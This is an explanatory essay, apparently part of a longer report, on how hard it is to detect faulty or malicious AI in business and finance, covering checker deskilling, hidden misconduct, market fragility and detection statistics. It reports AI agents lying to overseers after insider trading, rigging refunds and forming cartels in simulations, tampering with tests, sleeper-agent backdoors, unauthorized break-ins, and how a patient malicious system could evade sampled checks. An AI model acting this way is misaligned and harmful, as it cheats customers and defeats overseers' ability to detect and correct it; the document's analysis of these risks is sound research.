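Experts usually begin as juniors. A trainee accountant reconciles hundreds of ordinary accounts and learns from them what a strange one looks like. If AI takes over the ordinary accounts, companies save money now but train fewer people who could check the AI later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In the simple version of their model, the stock of experience settles at

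S_nm* = (T_m + T_sim) / d

where T_m is the share of human time spent on routine, measurable work, T_sim is the share spent on deliberate practice, such as training in a simulator, and d is the rate at which experience is lost. Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and a tenth of all experience disappears each year. Experience settles at 5. If automation cuts routine work to 10% of people's time, it settles at 2. Verification then costs two and a half times as much, so the $50 check costs $125. To keep experience at 5, people would have to spend 40% of their time practising, without the output that routine work used to provide.

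Experts also help AI replace them. Each time a lawyer corrects a contract that an AI drafted, the correction becomes training data for the next version. This has been called the "Codifier's Curse". A lawyer can't prevent it by refusing the work, because another lawyer will take the job.

The paper's main remedy is practice with simulations, which AI could make cheaper and better. Pilots already train for engine failures this way. But the paper acknowledges that simulation has a limit, because any task a computer can simulate perfectly is one AI can also automate. The tasks that most need human checkers may be the hardest to practise.

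### Evidence on skill loss

The clearest measurement of skill loss among professionals comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The researchers compared examinations the doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterward.

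A fall of six percentage points is large for experienced doctors, and the patients with missed growths would have gone home believing they were healthy. But the study did not assign doctors or patients at random. The centres also did far more examinations in the second period, 1,382 including those with AI, so tired or hurried doctors could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have become less attentive once they were used to having help.

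Catalini and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Athey, Bryan and Gans that fits this second explanation. In the model, workers put less effort into gathering information when an AI usually makes the decision. A company can therefore do better by leaving decisions with people, even if the AI predicts better.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers completed tasks with a Python library they didn't know, half of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people need to check an AI's work. The experiment was small and tested people right after a single session,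 so it can't show whether the gap would persist over months of work.

Surveys are weaker evidence. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 office workers about their use of AI. Those who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, but the study didn't test how well anyone could do the work without AI.

Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was mainly in jobs where AI replaces tasks, while employment held steady or grew where AI assists workers. Catalini and colleagues attribute the decline to companies freezing their hiring of beginners, not to mass layoffs. Hiring fewer beginners now could leave the economy with fewer experts in ten years, but employment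 figures don't measure skill, and some of these people may be learning elsewhere.

These findings make it plausible that checkers will get worse at catching AI mistakes, but none of the studies followed a profession long enough to show such a decline.

### Where the model is weak

Catalini and colleagues don't estimate the model's main parameters, including alignment, the verified share and the rate of drift, and they leave the full mathematics of several extensions to a later version. The figures of 4 and 24 units illustrate how the equation works and are not estimates of the hidden loss today. Alignment would be especially hard to estimate because it has to describe work that nobody has checked.

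The evidence cited for this argument suggests that AI work can look better than it is. Google's DORA reports on software development found that teams using more AI felt more productive but released less stable software. In another study, AI models in training learned to pass tests by tampering with the tests instead of fixing the code. These findings support the claim that hidden losses can build up, but they don't show how large the losses are.

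A more serious problem is that only verified AI work adds to output in the model, so unverified work that happens to be good counts for nothing. In the worked example, 40 of the first 100 units went unverified, and with alignment at 0.9, 36 of those were sound. The table compares the model's treatment with one that counts sound work in full. The comparison assumes that a faulty unit removes as much value as a sound unit adds, and it leaves out the rest of the production equation.

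| | 100 units of AI work | 300 units of AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 60 | 60 |
| Unverified but sound | 36 | 216 |
| Unverified and faulty (the hidden loss) | 4 | 24 |
| Net gain if unverified sound work counts for nothing | 56 | 36 |
| Net gain if unverified sound work counts in full | 92 | 252 |

Tripling the AI's work makes the economy worse off on the first count and much better off on the second. The second count seems closer to the truth for ordinary work, because a purchasing AI that buys the right goods at the right price saves its company money whether or not anyone checks. On that count, unverified work does net harm only if a faulty unit costs more than nine times what a sound unit is worth. A contract that bankrupts the company could cost that much, but a slightly overpriced box of printer paper is unlikely to.

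Catalini and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They describe the hidden loss as "counterfeit utility", work that uses real resources and passes every test but fails its purpose, and they stress that a perfectly aligned AI would cause none. In their examples, such as software with a buried security flaw, one fault can cost far more than the work was worth. The size of the worst faults therefore matters most, but the equation counts every faulty unit the same.

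The model is also ambiguous about experience. In the basic equation, verification costs less when experts know more, but in an extension where expert wages rise faster than experience, it costs more. Taken literally, the extension implies that a less experienced workforce would make checking cheaper, which contradicts the warning about missing juniors. The extension is probably meant to describe a shortage of top experts, where wages rise because few remain, but the equation doesn't separate the number of experts from how much each one knows.

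Finally, verification may get easier. The paper accepts this, and much of its advice is about how to make it happen. Some results, such as mathematical proofs, are far easier to check than to produce. Tamper-proof records of what an agent did, and which data it used, can save an investigator days of work. Better monitoring tools can shorten the feedback delay by showing early signs of trouble, as missed payments in a mortgage's first year do. The paper is more sceptical about using AI to check AI, since systems with similar designs can miss the same errors.

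They also accept that people will have to check samples, but the equation undervalues sampling. If people verify 60 randomly chosen units out of 300, the verified share is only 0.2. Yet if a tenth of the AI's work is faulty, the sample will contain about six faulty units, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1 in 500. The checkers would learn that the batch of 300 had a problem, and the company could stop or repair the AI. Sampling works only for faults that an expert can recognize on inspection. A checker could approve 60 reasonable mortgages and miss that the AI had lent to thousands of people who worked for the same struggling employer.

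## The case that a malicious AI would stay unnoticed

Checking a random sample of an AI's work is effective when the AI makes honest mistakes, because it makes them whether or not anyone will look. It may not work on a malicious AI that can tell which cases a person will check, or that only does things a checker would approve.

The argument for this view is that operators usually shut down a system after it does visible harm, so a system has a reason to avoid harm that people notice if it or its maker gains from keeping it running. Suppose a malicious AI handles a large company's payments to suppliers. It could divert $50 million in one day, which the company would certainly notice, or $4 million a year in small overpayments. If the company has a 5% chance each year of discovering the overpayments, they continue for 20 years on average and cost $80 million. If the chance is 10%, they cost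 $40 million on average, which is less than the single large theft. The overpayments take more on average only when the yearly chance of discovery is below 8%.

The threat of shutdown may be weaker than this assumes, which would give a malicious AI less need to hide. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, points out that financial firms can't simply turn off AI systems they depend on, because the shutdown might cause more disruption than the fault.

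### What a clean year tells the owner

Bayes' rule shows how much an owner should learn from a year without visible trouble. In its simplest form it multiplies the odds that a system is malicious by a ratio:

odds after a clean year = odds before × (chance that a malicious system has a clean year / chance that a sound system has one)

If a sound system and a patient malicious one are equally likely to have a clean year, the ratio is 1 and the owner learns nothing from a clean year. The table starts from a 1% chance that the system is malicious. It assumes that a sound system has a clean year 90% of the time and that each year's result is independent of the others. Both percentages are illustrative.

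| If a malicious system would be | Its chance of a clean year | Chance that the system is malicious after 1 clean year | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 45% | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| Patient | 90% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Extremely careful | 95% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

In the bottom row, a spotless record makes the owner slightly more suspicious, because a sound system would have had the occasional bad year.

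The owner won't know which row applies. If half of malicious systems are careless and half are patient, a few clean years reduce the chance of malice from 1% to about 0.5%. Further clean years barely change it, because the owner has already ruled out nearly all the careless systems.

Under Bayes' rule, a quiet record won't reduce a suspicion that an AI is malicious and waiting, but it also gives someone who started with a probability of one in a million no reason to raise it much. The rule doesn't determine the initial 1%.

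Bad years are hard to interpret too. Danielsson and Uthemann note that nobody can measure financial risk directly, so it is often unclear whether a poor result came from misconduct or bad luck. An owner learns more from a check if malicious systems fail it more often than sound ones do, but even a good check produces many false alarms when few systems are malicious. Suppose 10 of 1,000 systems are malicious, and a check catches half of them but also flags 5% of the sound ones. Only 5 of the roughly 55 systems it flags are malicious.

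### Where the malice comes from

Some malicious systems do what their operators want. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) describes well-funded financial firms that look for ways around controls, preferably ways that rivals and regulators will find hard to detect. An AI told to maximize profit could manipulate a market without an illegal order from its operator. An operator could also use AI to create market stress deliberately and profit from knowing that a shock is coming. Internal monitoring does little to stop this because the people who receive the warnings profit from the misconduct. Regulators might also miss the misconduct if they rely on the same AI as the firm.

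People may also be more willing to cheat through a machine. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Participants were significantly more likely to cheat when they could hand the task to an AI. The AI systems were also far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

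In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues found that outside observers could limit the harm when misreported die rolls might cost a charity money. But few such observers may remain once AI has replaced a company's clerks.

An insider can turn a system against its own operator. Danielsson and Uthemann expect the most common malicious users of AI to be employees of financial firms, who would mostly stay within the law while harming society and sometimes their employer. For example, a trader might have an AI look for deals that raise this year's bonus but leave the bank with losses later. Other insiders may alter the system itself, as US prosecutors allege a researcher at the hedge fund Two Sigma did. The employer wants to catch these insiders, but they often know which checks to expect.

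An altered system can also behave normally until someone triggers it. Danielsson and Uthemann cite research by Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that usually act as expected but give deceptive answers after a special instruction. If nobody gave that instruction, years of ordinary use would reveal nothing. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) adds that an attacker needs to find only one weakness in the financial system, while its defenders have to watch all of it.

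A system may also turn malicious without anyone intending it. In the second part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes systems that learn to seek influence. Such a system would score well in training, because good results are a way to gain influence. Its designers therefore can't use the training score to distinguish it from a system that pursues their goals.

Christiano expects such a system to be useful at first, earning money for its owners and giving sensible advice so that more people consult it. If owners give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. People could build automated defenses, but these work only while they can outthink the systems they are meant to catch, and the defenses might learn to seek influence themselves.

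Some systems would still fail openly, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. Christiano worries that fixing small failures promptly could prevent the medium-sized ones that would have persuaded people to pay for an expensive remedy. The quiet period in his scenario ends during a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, when many systems fail together and people can't recover. He also allows for a version in which leaders lose control without any disaster.

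He admitted that he didn't know how often training would produce such systems. One reason to expect them is that influence would be useful for many different goals. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it was capable of this kind of strategy. He considered the problem "very plausible" by default, though he was reasoning about future systems and had no experiment to support an estimate.

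### Misconduct in simulated businesses

Researchers can at least test whether AI agents will cheat for profit without being asked. In a 2023 test, Scheurer and colleagues told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable, but it still traded on an illegal stock tip and then lied to its overseers.

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School have since worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety company, to test 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes the experiment. Each agent managed a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500 and a few chips and sodas. It had to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with complaints. Some agents worked alone, while others shared a market with three rivals they could email. The researchers told the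 agents to maximize profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

The agents denied refunds by claiming that defects were normal variation, invented company policies to avoid returns, and fixed prices with competitors. Three of them formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices.

Each agent paid $2 a day to operate, plus a charge for the text it processed, so thinking cost money. In their reasoning logs, the agents weighed refund requests carefully at first but later dismissed most of them, often without review. A real business could impose small losses like these on many customers for years.

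Soltes calls the misconduct deliberate. But no real customer lost anything, the working paper was still in peer review when the Harvard Gazette described it, and the article doesn't give the rate of misconduct for any model. The researchers found much of the evidence in the agents' own reasoning and emails. The study supports the claim that agents will cheat customers for profit, but it is much weaker evidence that they could hide this from an owner who reads the logs.

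An owner who looks only at profit might be pleased with an AI that cheats. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record on Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' standard version of the vending simulation, while fabricating supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. TechRepublic cautions that this doesn't prove the model would do the same in a live business.

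Testing agents one at a time can miss some kinds of misconduct. *CoffeeBench* (2026) had six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days. It gave both roasters the same revenue target and changed the model that ran one of them. Whether misconduct occurred depended on both the agent that proposed it and the other party. An agent could therefore pass every test alone and still join a cartel with a willing partner.

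### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

AI agents have also entered real computer systems without permission, and one case gives some idea of how long discovery takes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on July 11–13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and published a technical report on August 26.

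On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. At least three months passed between the earliest tests and the disclosure, including the time Anthropic took to find the breaches and then announce them. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month, the Associated Press reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government sites during the summer.

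Hugging Face knew about the attack within five days of its start, which is quick, but OpenAI needed nine days to connect the attack to its own agents. Both companies were studying these systems closely. A retailer with an AI purchasing agent would probably keep fewer records and have fewer people able to read them.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

Nobody has yet found a malicious AI that harmed an economy for years. Any one patient system could have gone unnoticed, but it is less likely that a large number of them all did. If 60 malicious systems were running and each had a 5% chance of discovery this year, the chance of finding at least one would be about 95%, so a year without discoveries would be good evidence that few such systems exist. If each had only a 0.5% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be about 26%, and a year without discoveries would be weak evidence.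 There has also been little time for a long fraud by an autonomous agent, since few firms have given agents broad autonomy.

Ordinary error, rather than malice, explains many of the known failures. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and had lost money by the end of the month. In a shopping simulation described in *We let AI agents break the rules on Black Friday* (Dumey, 2026), most agents followed the rules, but one stole a television.

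Known failures are a biased sample because honest mistakes are easier to find than failures somebody has tried to hide. Error can also lead to misconduct. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters et al., 2026) simulated small businesses run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt through ordinary failures to coordinate. The pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, and some of the available tools were harmful. An investigator who traced such a case to its beginning would find a badly timed order and no sign of malice.

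Staying hidden for long is also difficult, because the system has to pursue the same aim for years and track what people are monitoring. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) recorded an agent that declared its simulated business dead, surrendered the assets to the FBI and reported a cybercrime that wasn't happening. An agent that confused could not have kept a fraud secret for ten years. Owners also replace their models often, so a hidden aim would have to survive each replacement.

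That agent is from early 2025, and newer agents have managed a simulated business for a year while making sophisticated deals. A simulated year is still far from ten real years, and even the three-member cartel fell apart. The difficulty applies mainly to systems with their own learned goals. When an operator or insider is behind the harm, that person provides the lasting goal, knows at least some of the checks and can set up the next model in the same way.

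An AI system might stay unnoticed without knowing what people are watching. If its trainers penalize only the misconduct they detect, training can remove that misconduct and leave the rest, producing a system that misbehaves where nobody looks. It would have no plan for avoiding a new kind of check, so an owner who varied the checks and kept the records outside its reach would have a fair chance of catching it.

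## The case that calm markets hide growing risk

Economists who study financial crises distrust a record of calm markets even when nobody is hiding anything. If borrowers repay their loans and prices barely move for years, lenders become willing to lend more and investors to borrow more. The next large fall in prices then does more damage than it would have after a decade of larger price swings. An AI that manages money in such a period may add to the danger while its results improve.

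### How good years encourage borrowing

*The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) sorts borrowers into three groups by which debt payments their income can cover. "Hedge" borrowers can pay the interest and repay the loan. "Speculative" borrowers can pay the interest but need a new loan when the old one falls due. "Ponzi" borrowers can't pay the interest, so they have to borrow more or sell assets.

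Suppose a landlord earns $1.2 million a year from a building. The interest rate is 5%, and the bank also requires 5% of the original loan to be repaid each year. With a $10 million loan, the landlord owes $1 million a year and can pay it all, which makes them a hedge borrower. With a $20 million loan, they can pay the $1 million interest but have only $200,000 left for the $1 million repayment, so they are a speculative borrower. With a $30 million loan, the interest is $1.5 million, which is more than the building earns, so they are a Ponzi borrower. If the rate rises to 7%, interest on the $20 million loan rises to $1.4 million, and the speculative borrower becomes a Ponzi borrower even though the building's income hasn't changed.

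Minsky argued that an economy with mostly hedge borrowers tends to recover its balance, while one with many speculative and Ponzi borrowers tends to amplify disturbances. He also claimed that long periods of prosperity move an economy from the first state to the second. When credit tightens, borrowers short of cash have to sell assets, and asset values can collapse. He called the shift towards instability a theorem, but the paper doesn't prove it or estimate how long the shift takes.

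*A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (Brunnermeier and Sannikov, 2012) reached a related result mathematically. In the model, "experts" borrow from households to buy machines and buildings, which they can use more productively than households can. In normal times, experts absorb a loss by paying themselves less for a while. After an unusually large loss, they have to sell assets, which lowers prices and makes every other expert poorer too. Lower risk in the underlying economy can produce more extreme swings in a crisis, because experts respond to the lower risk by borrowing more. Brunnermeier and Sannikov call this the volatility paradox.

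An investor with $10 million might accept losing half of it in a bad year. If prices fall 20% in a bad year, the investor can hold $25 million of assets. If bad years become milder and prices fall only 10%, the same investor can hold $50 million, $40 million of it borrowed. A 20% fall is now rarer, but it would wipe out the investor's entire $10 million.

Everyone in the model acts sensibly, and the experts know that shocks will come and allow for them. Better tools for sharing risk don't help, because the experts use them to borrow even more. The model doesn't include AI, but it suggests that an AI that really reduced everyday risk could leave the financial system more fragile.

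### A spotless record without skill

A single fund's record can mislead in a simpler way. Suppose a fund gains 1% in a normal month and has a 1% chance each month of losing everything. The expected value of each dollar after a month is 0.99 × 1.01 = 0.9999 dollars, so the expected gain is roughly zero. But the chance that the fund gains 1% every month for three years is 0.99³⁶, or about 70%.

If 1,000 people each start such a fund with $1 million, after three years about 700 will have had no losses and will have gained 43%. The other 300 will have lost everything, so investors looking for a fund will see only the successful ones. After ten years, about 300 funds will still have had no losses, and each will have more than tripled its money.

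The manager doesn't need any skill to do this. A fund with $100 million can charge $1 million for a contract that pays the buyer $101 million if an event with a 1 in 100 chance happens that month. Usually the event doesn't happen and the fund keeps the $1 million. Statistical tests meant to separate skill from luck fail here because they estimate the fund's risk from months in which the loss didn't occur.

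Andrew Lo, an economist at MIT, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners to show how well this can work. It sold put options, which pay the buyer if the market falls below a set level, and used the proceeds to sell more. According to *Econbrowser on Hedge Fund Risk* (2009), the simulated fund would have turned $100 million in 1992 into $2.7 billion by 1999 without a losing year. The same sum in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would have grown to $367 million.

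Over eight years, those totals work out at about 51% a year for the fund and 18% for the index. (The rates usually quoted, 41% and 16%, fit the totals only if they are continuously compounded.) An investor comparing the two records would have had good reason to choose Lo's fund. If the fund had run long enough, a large fall in the market would have wiped it out.

Selling insurance against a crash can still be worthwhile. *Option Strategies* cites a study by Coval and Shumway in which selling a combination of S&P 500 options earned an average of 3.15% a week, unusually high even for the risk involved. It also quotes the fund manager Victor Niederhoffer, who told his investors about "very large losses" after being "successful for a long time". Option sellers may be earning a fair reward for taking a risk that others want to avoid, but their returns before a crash don't show whether the reward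 is large enough.

### Why performance fees can't separate skill from imitation

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008) turns the trick into a general argument about pay. Suppose a skilled manager turns $100 million into $110 million in a year. An imitator who also starts with $100 million sells a contract for $10 million that has a 1 in 11 chance of paying the buyer $110 million. The price is fair because one eleventh of $110 million is $10 million. Ten times out of eleven, the imitator pays nothing and ends the year with $110 million, just like the skilled manager.

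The same method works over longer periods. Ignoring interest, the chance of success is 1 divided by the growth factor the imitator wants to match, so an imitator has about a 50% chance of matching someone who doubles clients' money.

A contract that pays for returns has to pay a successful imitator as much as a skilled manager. Suppose the manager of the 1%-a-month fund looks after $100 million and keeps 20% of each year's gain, with no penalty for losses. In a year without a collapse, the fund gains $12.7 million and the manager takes $2.5 million. Allowing for the 11% chance of a collapse during the year, the manager earns about $2.2 million on average, while the clients lose about $2.4 million.

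Their later paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using returns alone. Postponing bonuses doesn't solve the problem, because 70% of the 1%-a-month funds would still have clean records after three years. Clawbacks, which make managers return past bonuses after a loss, don't solve it either. Foster and Young also considered fining managers for poor results or making them invest their own money in the fund, but found that neither is a complete remedy because managers can trade options and similar contracts. For example, a manager with money in the fund could privately buy protection against the event that would ruin it.

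The result assumes that investors see only the returns. If they can see what the fund holds and understand the strategy, a promise to pay $101 million is easy to notice. The operator of an AI has an advantage over a hedge fund's clients here, since the operator can usually inspect every order. But the exposure may be harder to recognize if it comes from many small decisions, such as thousands of loans to people who depend on the same industry.

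### AI trained on records with few crises

An AI could learn the imitator's strategy even if nobody intended to deceive. Training favours whatever worked in the data, and in data without a crash, selling crash insurance looks like risk-free profit. Danielsson and Uthemann note that a typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. If each year's risk were independent, a 20-year record would have a 62% chance of containing no crisis. An AI could therefore train on every trade from those 20 years and still learn nothing about how such a crisis unfolds.

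Risk limits may not prevent this. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes a trading AI that must keep its value-at-risk below a limit. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in 100. It doesn't measure how large those rarer losses are. The AI could sell a contract that loses $200 million on one day in 2,000, or about once in eight years, and its daily value-at-risk would hardly change. It wouldn't need to deceive anyone, because it would be doing what its instructions reward.

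The paper, a working draft for the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers in August 2026, also describes a hypothetical AI trained on decades of falling interest rates. Long-dated bonds gain value when rates fall, so the AI would have earned good returns during training by holding them. It might learn to hold long-dated bonds rather than to look for good returns. If rates then rose for years, it would competently keep holding these bonds as they lost value.

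Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to be much better at supervising individual firms day to day than at preventing rare crises. They compare tasks by several criteria, and this shortened version of their table includes four.

| Task | Data to learn from | How much the rules change | Objectives | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, compliance and consumer protection | Ample | Very little | Clear | Small |
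| Risk management at firms and routine forecasting | Ample | Very little | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank or severe market turmoil | Rare | Completely | Complex | Severe |
| Global systemic crisis | Very rare or none | Completely | Complex and conflicting | Very severe |

More data on past crises would help only partly, because crises differ in their details. The authorities realised only after the 2008 crisis had begun that it spread mainly through risky US mortgages repackaged into complex securities. Firms also change their behaviour when regulators change the rules, which makes the old data less useful. And some solutions have no precedent, such as the new method Sweden's central bank created in 1992 to resolve a crisis by separating a failing bank's good assets from its bad ones.

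Firms also behave differently once a crisis starts. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, suggest that financial firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the other. An AI trained mainly on the 999 days would have the least data on how firms behave in a crisis, when its decisions matter most.

They expect AI to make everyday price swings smaller and extreme events worse. When a fall in prices looks minor, an AI does best by holding or buying, which steadies the market. When a crisis that could bankrupt its firm looks likely, it does best by selling before everyone else. A crisis that once took days or weeks could then unfold in minutes or hours. Combined with the volatility paradox, this suggests a particularly bad outcome in which AI calms markets, the calm leads investors to borrow more, and the eventual crash leaves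 them less time to react.

### Trust that grows with a good record

Good years can also encourage people to give an AI more authority. Danielsson and Uthemann describe how AI earns trust on simple, repetitive tasks and then gets harder ones. A bank might use an AI to detect card fraud for five years and find very few mistakes. The bank could reasonably trust it with more fraud cases, but that record is almost no evidence of how the AI would manage its cash during a bank run.

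Brunnermeier's paper is mainly about this kind of trust. Depositors rely on auditors, supervisors and courts instead of checking their bank's loans themselves. He argues that such trust is justified when somebody understands each part of the system and institutions can detect and punish failures. AI could undermine it through what he calls "asymmetric understanding", in which an AI can predict how people will respond but people systematically misread the AI.

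An AI may follow a rule that nobody can translate into familiar concepts, whereas a trader's secret would make sense to other traders if it were revealed. Brunnermeier compares this to a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert commentators at first took for a mistake. The experts eventually understood the move, so people can come to understand what an AI is doing, but a bank may not have time to wait.

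People can trust something they don't understand. They used aspirin for about seven decades before a scientist explained how it worked. Unlike aspirin, whose effects are stable, an AI may change with every update and adapt to whoever is checking it, so a good record for last year's version is weaker evidence about this year's.

Brunnermeier also expects markets to become less stable if people can't tell why AI traders moved a price. Human traders often stop a fall by buying when something looks too cheap. If they don't understand the fall, they may stay out and let it continue. He suggests keeping a separate market for slow, simple orders, where people could still trade if AI trading malfunctioned. This would make markets less efficient in normal times. He calls his policy ideas speculative, doesn't estimate how likely the bad scenario is, and thinks AI's advantages probably outweigh its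 dangers.

### Similar models and shared suppliers

Shared models can make a quiet record even more misleading. Suppose ten banks each use an AI with a 1% chance a year of causing the bank to fail. If the AIs fail independently, there is a 37% chance that all ten banks survive for ten years. If all the banks use one model that would fail everywhere at once, the chance is 90%. The expected number of bank failures is the same in both cases, but with the shared model they all happen together, so a decade without any is much more likely.

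Danielsson and Uthemann expect a few AI suppliers to dominate because good AI systems require large amounts of data, expensive computing power and scarce staff. Banks that use the same supplier may see the same risks and try to sell the same assets at the same time. They cite the 1987 crash as a precedent, when trading programs sold because prices were falling, which pushed prices down further. They put the one-day fall at 23%.

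Financial authorities have raised the same concern. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund warned that AI could make markets faster and more volatile under stress, though it also expected AI to help with risk management. A month later the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, said AI's main risks to stability included dependence on a few suppliers and more closely correlated trading. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a flaw common to widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk.

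The Bank of England's 2026 survey shows that UK financial firms already get many of their AI models from the same few suppliers. It doesn't show that the firms' systems would act alike, since two banks could use the same model for different tasks or give it different data and instructions. How closely systems act together may also depend on the type of AI. Brunnermeier cites experiments by Anand and colleagues (2025) in which simple trial-and-error learning programs coordinated more than large language models did. The language models behaved differently from one another, but also unpredictably.

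### Reasons to doubt the danger

Supervisors already use stress tests to look for losses that haven't happened yet. A stress test might estimate what a bank would lose if share prices halved and unemployment doubled, even if the bank has never been through such a year. Lo's fund would have failed such a test on its first day, because the options it had sold specified what it would owe after a crash. The test works only if the tester can see the positions, which supervisors can demand from a bank but clients often can't demand from a hedge fund.

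Stress tests are less reliable when the danger comes from how firms react to one another. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that a central bank could connect its own AI to the AI systems of private firms. The central bank would give each system a scenario, combine their responses, work out the effect on the market and send the result back for another round. This could reveal a rush to sell that no single firm's test would show, but they concede that firms would find ways to game the exercise. Brunnermeier proposes a simpler addition to stress tests, a scenario in which a widely used AI model fails or its supplier suddenly withdraws it. This would test whether banks could switch to a rival or an older version.

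AI could also make the financial system safer. It can measure ordinary market risk well, search for fraud and help supervisors run many more crisis scenarios than their staff could run alone. The volatility paradox is a reason to watch how much firms borrow as risk falls, but it doesn't show that the harm from extra borrowing always outweighs the benefit.

There is little evidence that AI has already increased systemic risk. Danielsson and Uthemann wrote in 2024 that no notable crisis had yet resulted from AI, and they relied on older trading programs to imagine what one might look like. Brunnermeier's 2026 examples of unstable automated trading date from 2010 and 2014. Few financial firms let AI agents act with broad autonomy, so there has been little opportunity for such a crisis.

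Calm by itself is weak evidence of danger, because a sound financial system is also calm most of the time. Rising debt and exposure are better signs. A central bank can check whether borrowers' debts are growing faster than their incomes, and an AI's operator can calculate how much the AI's current positions would lose in a crash. If neither the ratio of debt to income nor the potential loss has risen during the quiet years, Minsky's argument gives little reason to worry.

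## How long it takes to tell a small loss from noise

The four views disagree about whether anyone would find a faulty AI in time, and part of the answer can be calculated. If an AI loses half a percentage point a year, each year's results combine that loss with good or bad luck. The time an analyst needs to tell them apart depends on how large the loss is compared with how much luck changes the results.

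### The basic rule

Suppose an analyst knows that a sound system would earn 7% a year on average, while the faulty one averages 6.5%. Luck typically moves a year's return about 5 percentage points above or below its average, a distance called the standard deviation, or the noise. The analyst can therefore learn almost nothing about the AI from a single year's return of 4% or 11%.

Averaging over several years helps because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of years, from 5 points after one year to 1 point after 25. At that stage it is still twice the size of the loss. The t-value compares the two:

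t = loss × √years / noise

A sound system produces a t-value beyond 2 in either direction only about 5% of the time, so analysts often treat 2 as the point where luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Setting t to 2 and solving for the years gives

years = (2 × noise / loss)²

For the fund, this is (2 × 5 / 0.5)², or 400 years. Even then, the analyst has only about an even chance of detecting the loss, because luck will push the actual t-value below 2 about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires an expected t-value of 2.8, which takes about 780 years. An analyst who tests only for losses needs about 620 years for the same chance.

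Because the ratio is squared, large faults can be detected much sooner. A loss of 5 points a year would take 4 years to detect. Price Action Lab, a trading blog, relays a similar example that the economist Kenneth French gave on a podcast. A manager who beats the market by 5 points a year, with 20 points of noise, needs a 64-year record to reach a t-value of 2. MoneyWeek's *Fund manager performance* reports an estimate by Lester Seigel and Ramasastry Ambarish that telling a manager's skill from luck can take up to 175 years.

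Checking the fund more often doesn't help. With 250 trading days in a year, the loss is 0.002 points a day and the noise is about 0.32 points. The rule then gives 100,000 trading days, which is again 400 years.

### Removing the noise with a comparison

Much of a fund's luck comes from the market, so it also affects other funds. If an analyst subtracts the return of a reference system that faces the same market, the shared luck cancels out. With 0.5 points of noise left in the difference, the wait falls from 400 years to 4. An 80% chance of detecting the loss takes about 8 years.

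The two systems have to behave very similarly for this to work. If each has 5 points of noise, the noise in the difference is 5 × √(2 × (1 − correlation)), where a correlation of 1 means their noise is identical.

| Correlation between the two systems | Noise in the difference | Years to an expected t-value of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.5 points | 4 |
| 0.98 | 1 point | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 points | 80 |
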